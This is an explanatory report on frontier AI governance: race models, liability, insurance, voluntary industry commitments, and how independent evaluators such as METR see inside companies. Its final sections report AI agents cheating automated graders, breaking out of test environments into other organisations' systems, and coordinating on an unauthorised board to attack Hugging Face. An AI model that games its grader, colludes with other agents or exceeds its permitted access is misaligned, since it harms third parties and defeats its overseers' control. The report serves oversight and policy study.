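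*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each incentive matters in a scenario with three labs. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they would take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

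Two forces, which correspond roughly to s and m, separate these outcomes. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds for the industry, and each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. The risk would fall from 75% to 33% if labs counted all the danger to the industry but still competed for the prize, and to 12% if they still counted only a third but speed won no prize. Making companies liable for harm would help a lot in this scenario, but much of the race would remain.

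The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from another group's scenario, and the result depends on it. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the uncounted danger matters only slightly more than the prize on average. The common rule is also extreme, cutting capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47%.

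Gan also calculates that if one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. This partly supports Häggström's call for companies to stop unilaterally, since one lab's restraint lowers the risk, but it supports Wheeler's case for common standards more strongly.

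There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

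The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and corporate boards may behave differently from volunteers in a short game. Still, the patterns fit the models and suggest that a larger penalty may do less than expected while a rival is pulling ahead.

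### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also encourage responsible practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and says companies can adopt each other's published safety techniques. In the formula, a good reputation lowers m, and could make it negative if safety wins more business than it loses.

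Some evidence supports Amodei's argument that a responsible company can push its rivals to improve. Rivals soon followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can give up a launch for the sake of a safer product. But Amodei's evidence about hiring comes from his own experience at a company that benefits from the argument, and he acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also says the effect is strongest when the responsible company leads, although leading speeds up the whole field.

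Competition probably rewards safety where customers can see the difference. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. A company that solved this problem would win customers in finance and other fields where mistakes are expensive. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this kind, since a customer who relies on an AI agent will eventually notice that it misreports its work. But customers can't see the benefit of a precaution against a rare catastrophe, because when no catastrophe happens, they can't tell whether the developer was careful or just lucky.

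Trout argues that companies neglect such precautions, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In addition, 70% of machine-learning researchers in a survey wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey measures opinion rather than spending, and Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the distinction between visible faults and rare disasters is sound.

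*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models how the risk of exposure affects whether developers take precautions. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe developer loses its whole share if the public finds out. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against a safe rival, it then gets two thirds of the market instead of half, unless it is exposed. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, the developer does better by being safe once the chance of exposure is above 25%. Reputation can therefore discipline a company, but only if outsiders have a fair chance of discovering what it does.

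One company's incident can also damage the reputation of others. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its own business. A careful company can therefore be harmed by its rivals' carelessness, while those rivals share the benefits of its caution. When competitive pressure grew, both OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks to take account of less careful rivals, which a strong race to the top should have made unnecessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, noting that it did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The share sale is weak evidence for this, because Amodei's whole strategy depends on Anthropic succeeding commercially. A better objection is that the strategy gives a company a reason to keep up with the race it wants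 to slow.

### How liability raises the company's share

Liability law directly raises the share of harm to others that a company must pay for. David Sacks relies on this mechanism when he prefers product liability to an approval process.

Under negligence, a company pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that compares the burden of a precaution, c, with the expected loss it would prevent, dH. In the example above, a company that skipped the $50 million precaution could owe $20 billion if the omission led to the disaster, but it would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care. This is a powerful incentive, but a court has to know which precautions were available and how well they would have worked, and in a field this new the developer may be the only party that knows.

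Strict liability avoids that problem, because the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It then has to weigh the precautions itself, using its own knowledge. It also has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, not just to do it carefully. But a company may give up useful work, because it pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit. Trout supports strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with a cap on the amount and only developers liable.

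A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In an ordinary negligence case, someone has already been harmed when a court considers whether the defendant met this duty. A statute can allow an earlier check. For example, a Senate draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they have taken such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

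### Where liability weakens

A company cannot pay more than it has, so a developer with $4 billion in assets that causes $20 billion of damage bears at most 20% of the harm, whatever the court orders. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The precaution in the example would cost this developer $80 million and save it $40 million, so it would decline the precaution even under perfect strict liability.

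Trout examined which AI companies could have survived a sudden $20 billion bill in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. Both have grown a great deal since. Trout also doubts that assets are the main problem, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If not, the race to build AI matters more than the size of the bill. But a catastrophe could cause far more than $20 billion in damage, and almost no company could pay $2 trillion.

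Victims must also prove who caused the harm. Suppose attackers use several AI models and some human expertise to break into a hospital network. The hospital may never learn which model mattered, and each developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded without its product. If victims can prove their case only one time in four, a company liable for full damages can expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm. Open-weight models make causation harder to prove, because someone may have removed the safeguards after release.

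Compensation cannot bring back the dead, and after human extinction there would be no claimant and no court. Even for lesser disasters, a lawsuit comes years after the decision, while a company in a close race can lose customers and investors within months. Rules that apply before release are better suited to such cases. Liability still helps indirectly if, as Trout expects, the precautions that prevent a $10 billion accident also make a much larger one less likely.

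### What the law says now

In the United States, developers mostly face ordinary law on negligence and defective products, which courts have not yet applied to an AI catastrophe. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold the industry liable for harm from its products.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). Senators who support this approach argue that it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal liability could also deter the managers of a company that has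 too little money to pay damages, if prosecutors can charge individuals.

Wu (2026) reported a week later, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This matters because victims of AI-assisted attacks often have no contract with the developer. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

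The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A claimant still has to show a defect, and an AI model that follows a criminal's instructions is not obviously defective.

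### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurer that expects to pay for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the company, refuse to cover it without certain safeguards, and charge careless customers more. This can counter moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because someone else pays for their accidents. In the running example, an insurer that covered the whole $20 billion would expect to pay $200 million less if the developer took the precaution. If it lowered this year's premium by that amount, the developer would save $200 million by giving up $80 million, so it would take the precaution.

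This works only if insurers offer coverage, developers buy it, and someone can estimate the risk. Trout found in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most small AI accidents, even if those policies did not mention AI. But standard policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for a single event, so the economy was largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

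Cover for smaller AI accidents was shrinking too. Trout noted in 2025 that insurers were writing more AI exclusions into their policies, and in August 2026 Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described growing interest in them. The same month, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, with no replacement available from insurers licensed in the ordinary state market. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported a think tank's September finding that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. The law firm article *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also describe new exclusions and the coverage disputes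 likely to follow.

Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, such as building contractors, rather than to frontier developers. But the exclusions show that insurers are limiting their exposure instead of supervising how companies manage the risk. A wealthy company without insurance at least bears its own losses. When a poorer uninsured company causes an accident, its victims have no insurer to turn to, which would have been the party most able to pay, and no insurer has a reason to inspect the company beforehand.

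Trout therefore wants the law to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Left to themselves, insurers may charge too little to win business, or settle for paperwork instead of real safeguards. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance subsidiary that covers only that developer. Joint owners would have a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. They might also agree on standards that suit them all, so a public authority would still need to check the insurer's work.

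Even this insurer could offer only limited coverage. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage on the commercial market, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. If a disaster cost $200 billion, a policy at that limit would cover a tenth of it, and the insurer would have no financial reason of its own to demand precautions against losses above the limit.

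## Whether companies keep the promises they make to governments

Neither courts nor insurers yet give frontier developers a strong reason to guard against catastrophes. Governments have meanwhile asked for voluntary commitments, usually from several companies at once. A company that takes precautions alone would lose sales, and a joint promise can prevent that. But each company has to believe the others will keep their word, and the companies' record of doing so since 2023 is mixed.

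### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
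3. protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated images and sound;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. research the risks to society;
8. support work on society's greatest challenges.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only those more powerful than the company's own best model. A company that signed in September could therefore release an untested model slightly weaker than its best without breaking its commitments.

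Wang, Huang and colleagues made the fullest check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. They used the White House's wording to split the eight promises into 30 actions, and asked whether each of the 16 companies had taken each action. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point for each action its documents showed it had taken, and nothing if the researchers found no such evidence.

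The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores for single actions varied far more, as these examples from Wang and colleagues show.

| Promised action | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a body for sharing safety information | 16 |
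| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every risk the White House listed | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Give safety teams real resources or authority | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

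Companies scored best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models of this kind and could get the points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, and many of them followed a shared industry standard.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% matches the individual scores. The companies also scored low, at 34%, on rewards for reporting flaws. This is odd, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

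The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months explain little of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The researchers suspect that the promises were closer to what the early signers were already doing. Inflection signed early but scored only 37%. The other six early signers averaged 74%, and they were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group. There are too few companies to tell whether signing early, joining the Forum or being a big developer made the difference.

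A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every action counts equally, and seven of the 30 concern public reporting while only three concern the security of weights, so good documentation raises a company's score more than good security does.

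The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Despite these limits, its main criticism, that the White House created no way to monitor the promises, still holds. As a result, more than a year later, even careful researchers could not tell whether companies had kept many of them.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

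The deadline prompted many of them to act. Writing from Paris, Wildeford described a flurry of announcements in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, released frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one. xAI released only a draft, then missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August.

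METR counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some of them may have published documents that METR did not count. Signatories that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

Companies have found it harder to keep their promise to hold back a dangerous model than their promise to publish. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its own unconditional promise to hold back such a model, and OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a risky model. It is arguable whether either change breaks the Seoul commitment, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them.

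The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on their safety practices in general, not only on their promises. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (which had signed at Seoul as Zhipu) each received a D. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

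An institute that campaigns for limits may choose demanding criteria, and the grades reflect what the experts consider adequate, which can be more than the companies promised. But the index and the White House study ranked the companies similarly, despite using different methods, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of Meta.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

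The agreement that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 has two names. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". On the same day, he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" in the accord's name refers to AI in general. The accord is therefore not about superintelligence in the usual sense of systems far more capable than people.

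Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The text fills one page, with a second for the signatures. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four steps, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

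1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Its controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and have to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
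4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, and said they would carry them out either way.

Large companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with standards that the company did not write. Under the accord, the company decides how its controls should work, and the outside auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a developer chooses to review 1% of what its AI agents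 do, the auditor can confirm that it reviews 1%, but the accord gives the auditor no basis for objecting that 1% is too little.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable. The accord is little more precise than the 2023 commitments. It arguably suits its signatories better, since five of the six are known mainly for building or using their own models rather than for selling chips. Adding an auditor is a real improvement in verification, but companies do not have to publish what the auditor finds, so the public still depends on what each company chooses to disclose.

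Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The clause on hacking responded to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached systems outside their test environments. Internal checks could have caught such problems earlier only if executives had acted on the findings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears directly from the internal team could help, provided its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

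### Who oversees the accord, and what a breach costs

Trump told reporters that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force he named the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

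The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which Wheeler had expected to hold companies to their 2023 promises.

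Other laws still apply to a company that breaks its promises. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, for example, lawyers filed a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law. That claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. But Wildeford points out that promises can matter indirectly. In negligence cases, courts often look at what similar companies do, so once most developers hire outside auditors, a developer that does not may find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

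The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the task force met the six companies on 3 December and set some. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company has to form its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but that missing the deadline still carries no penalty. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports the meeting and the deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

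This is more follow-up than the 2023 commitments received. An official who meets the companies and asks for results by a set date can embarrass a company that has none, and deadlines can prompt action, as the Seoul one did. However, the government that would have to complain about a missed deadline has also promised not to hold the industry back.

### A first step or a substitute for law

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). In August he had argued that a voluntary testing framework that the White House had not published would reassure nobody (Cato Institute, *Cato's Londoño*). The accord's text, at least, is public, so anyone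 can compare it with what the companies do.

Wildeford, who wrote more than a year before the accord, makes a fuller case for starting with promises. Regulators find it hard to write good rules for dangers that nobody understands well yet, and bad rules can do lasting damage. His example is American environmental reviews, which have delayed clean energy projects for years. Voluntary practice lets companies find out what works before lawmakers make it compulsory. Airlines first adopted safety standards through industry associations, and those standards later became the basis for federal regulation. The accord's sentence about future laws would allow AI companies' promises to develop into law in the same way.

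But he also doubts that AI allows enough time for this. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can go from guessing at a task to outperforming people within two or three years. Industries also learn from disasters. After a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911, the state passed its first dam safety law. Nobody would be left to pass such a law after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start and that binding rules will probably have to follow.

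The accord's critics object mainly to its reliance on the companies' own intentions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing" and that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair because the company chooses and pays the "independent" auditor that the accord calls for.

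Supporters and critics disagree more about what should follow the accord than about its text. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed it, each called it "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks, by contrast, treated it as a finished achievement, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's vagueness will matter little if Congress follows it with a law, because lawmakers can specify what the auditors must check, but if the accord becomes the reason for not passing a law, its vague terms will be all there is. A law may take a long time. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

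### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test their systems "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Companies can decide that a particular test is not appropriate, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the promise about testing.

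The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Six weeks earlier, at the White House, Google and Meta had agreed to outside audits, which suggests that companies choose their commitments partly by who is asking. A developer can point to one pledge while staying out of another, and no single pledge covers all of its rivals.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies usually publish what they promise to publish. All sixteen that made the White House commitments described what their models could do, and most of the Seoul signatories produced a safety framework. These documents cost little compared with training a model, anyone can see when one is missing, and describing a model's abilities also helps sell it. Fewer companies could show that they had kept promises to protect model weights from theft, give the government non-public information, or watch for insider threats.

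The White House study only partly supports the idea that companies keep cheap, visible promises and neglect the others. Its researchers counted only public evidence, so promises that are hard to see would have scored badly even if every company had kept them. They also did not measure what each promise cost to keep. Some results do not fit the pattern. Half of the companies earned no points for a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, although such a programme is visible and need not be expensive. Marking AI-generated images takes engineering work, but most of the companies that make such images do it, perhaps because they had a common standard to follow.

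Promises that companies have withdrawn are better evidence of how they act when a promise puts them at a disadvantage. In 2018 Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation, according to Wildeford. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise loosened their frameworks with less careful rivals in mind. Three prominent cases cannot establish a general rule, but in each, keeping the promise would have put the company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same.

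If that pattern holds, the six companies will probably hire their auditors by 31 December or soon after. Journalists will ask for the auditors' names, and the fee is small for companies of this size. A harder test will come when an auditor finds a serious weakness in a model just before a competitor releases its own. The accord lets the company decide whether to delay the release of its model.

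## What outside evaluators, auditors and employees can see inside a company

The September accord requires companies to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, but how much the outsider learns depends on what the company lets it see. Staff at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have done everything from running short tests on a model to working inside a developer's office. METR's reports are the best public evidence of how useful each kind of access is.

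### From public documents to a desk in the office

Anyone can compare a company's promises with its published account of what it did, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments, but that account may be incomplete.

Evaluators learn more if they can query the model itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. A failed task proves much less about what a model can do than a solved one. METR could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and said it would need more hard tasks to find one. It judged, based partly on a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

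An evaluator with access to internal records can check a company's claims against the company's own evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it could query the model for ten business days and read its reasoning. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator in this position has to trust that the company has shared everything important.

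Embedded evaluators depend less on what the company chooses to send. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that they verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how a company trains its models and the finished products. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace. They can ask engineers about anything odd in a log and request further logs.

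| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published what it promised | Whether its statements are true and complete |
| Model queries | That the model can do a task, or misbehaves in a given situation | The most it can do, and how the company guards and uses it |
| Internal records | Whether the company's claims match its own evidence | Whether it left anything important out |
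| Embedded evaluators | How staff apply the rules from day to day | Whether anyone's methods would reveal a hidden danger |

An outside evaluator's request for material can lead a company to find problems before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic had strong reason to search thoroughly, since it was about to publish the results, but the scan missed some relevant transcripts. The company noticed them only in August, while collecting material requested by METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then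 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Following the procedure and making the model safe

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure far more easily than whether the procedure makes a model safe, because the auditor can compare dated records with a written rule. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google proposes annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process. Such audits could catch a missed deadline like the one Anthropic reported in 2024, or a monitoring system that staff had switched off, but a company with weak rules could still pass every year.

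Judging the rules themselves is harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a method for assessing loss of control over AI equivalent to the calculations engineers use to tell whether a bridge will stand. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds most companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and therefore asks evaluators to spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, so that the industry can later agree on standards.

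### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can accept a company's conclusion and still reject much of its reasoning, as METR did in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the report, published in August, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It considered it unlikely that the models were hiding strong capabilities, thought that their known faults would do little harm, and found severe unknown faults very unlikely. It also expected its safeguards to limit much of the harm if it was wrong.

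*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers had no access to Anthropic's systems and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

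METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities does not carry over to a stronger model.

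The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that METR could read. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outsider with only the published report would have been too optimistic about it.

Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more information. METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible aim for anyone worried about a race, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material.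 But METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of this evidence, and outside scientists could not help because they had not seen it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far concerns OpenAI's attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. A mistake in the test gave some of them impossible tasks.

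According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automated grader. About 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the grader worked.

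OpenAI disclosed the break-in later that month. At the time, The Decoder described it as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that only one or two agents were involved. METR investigated, corrected the number, and reported that the agents were instead trying to understand the grader. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

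Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

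OpenAI also set the scope of METR's investigation, which did not cover the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, earlier incidents during training, or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two outside research firms published their findings on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's account of the attack before publication. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from METR's investigation about why the agents attacked, but not whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

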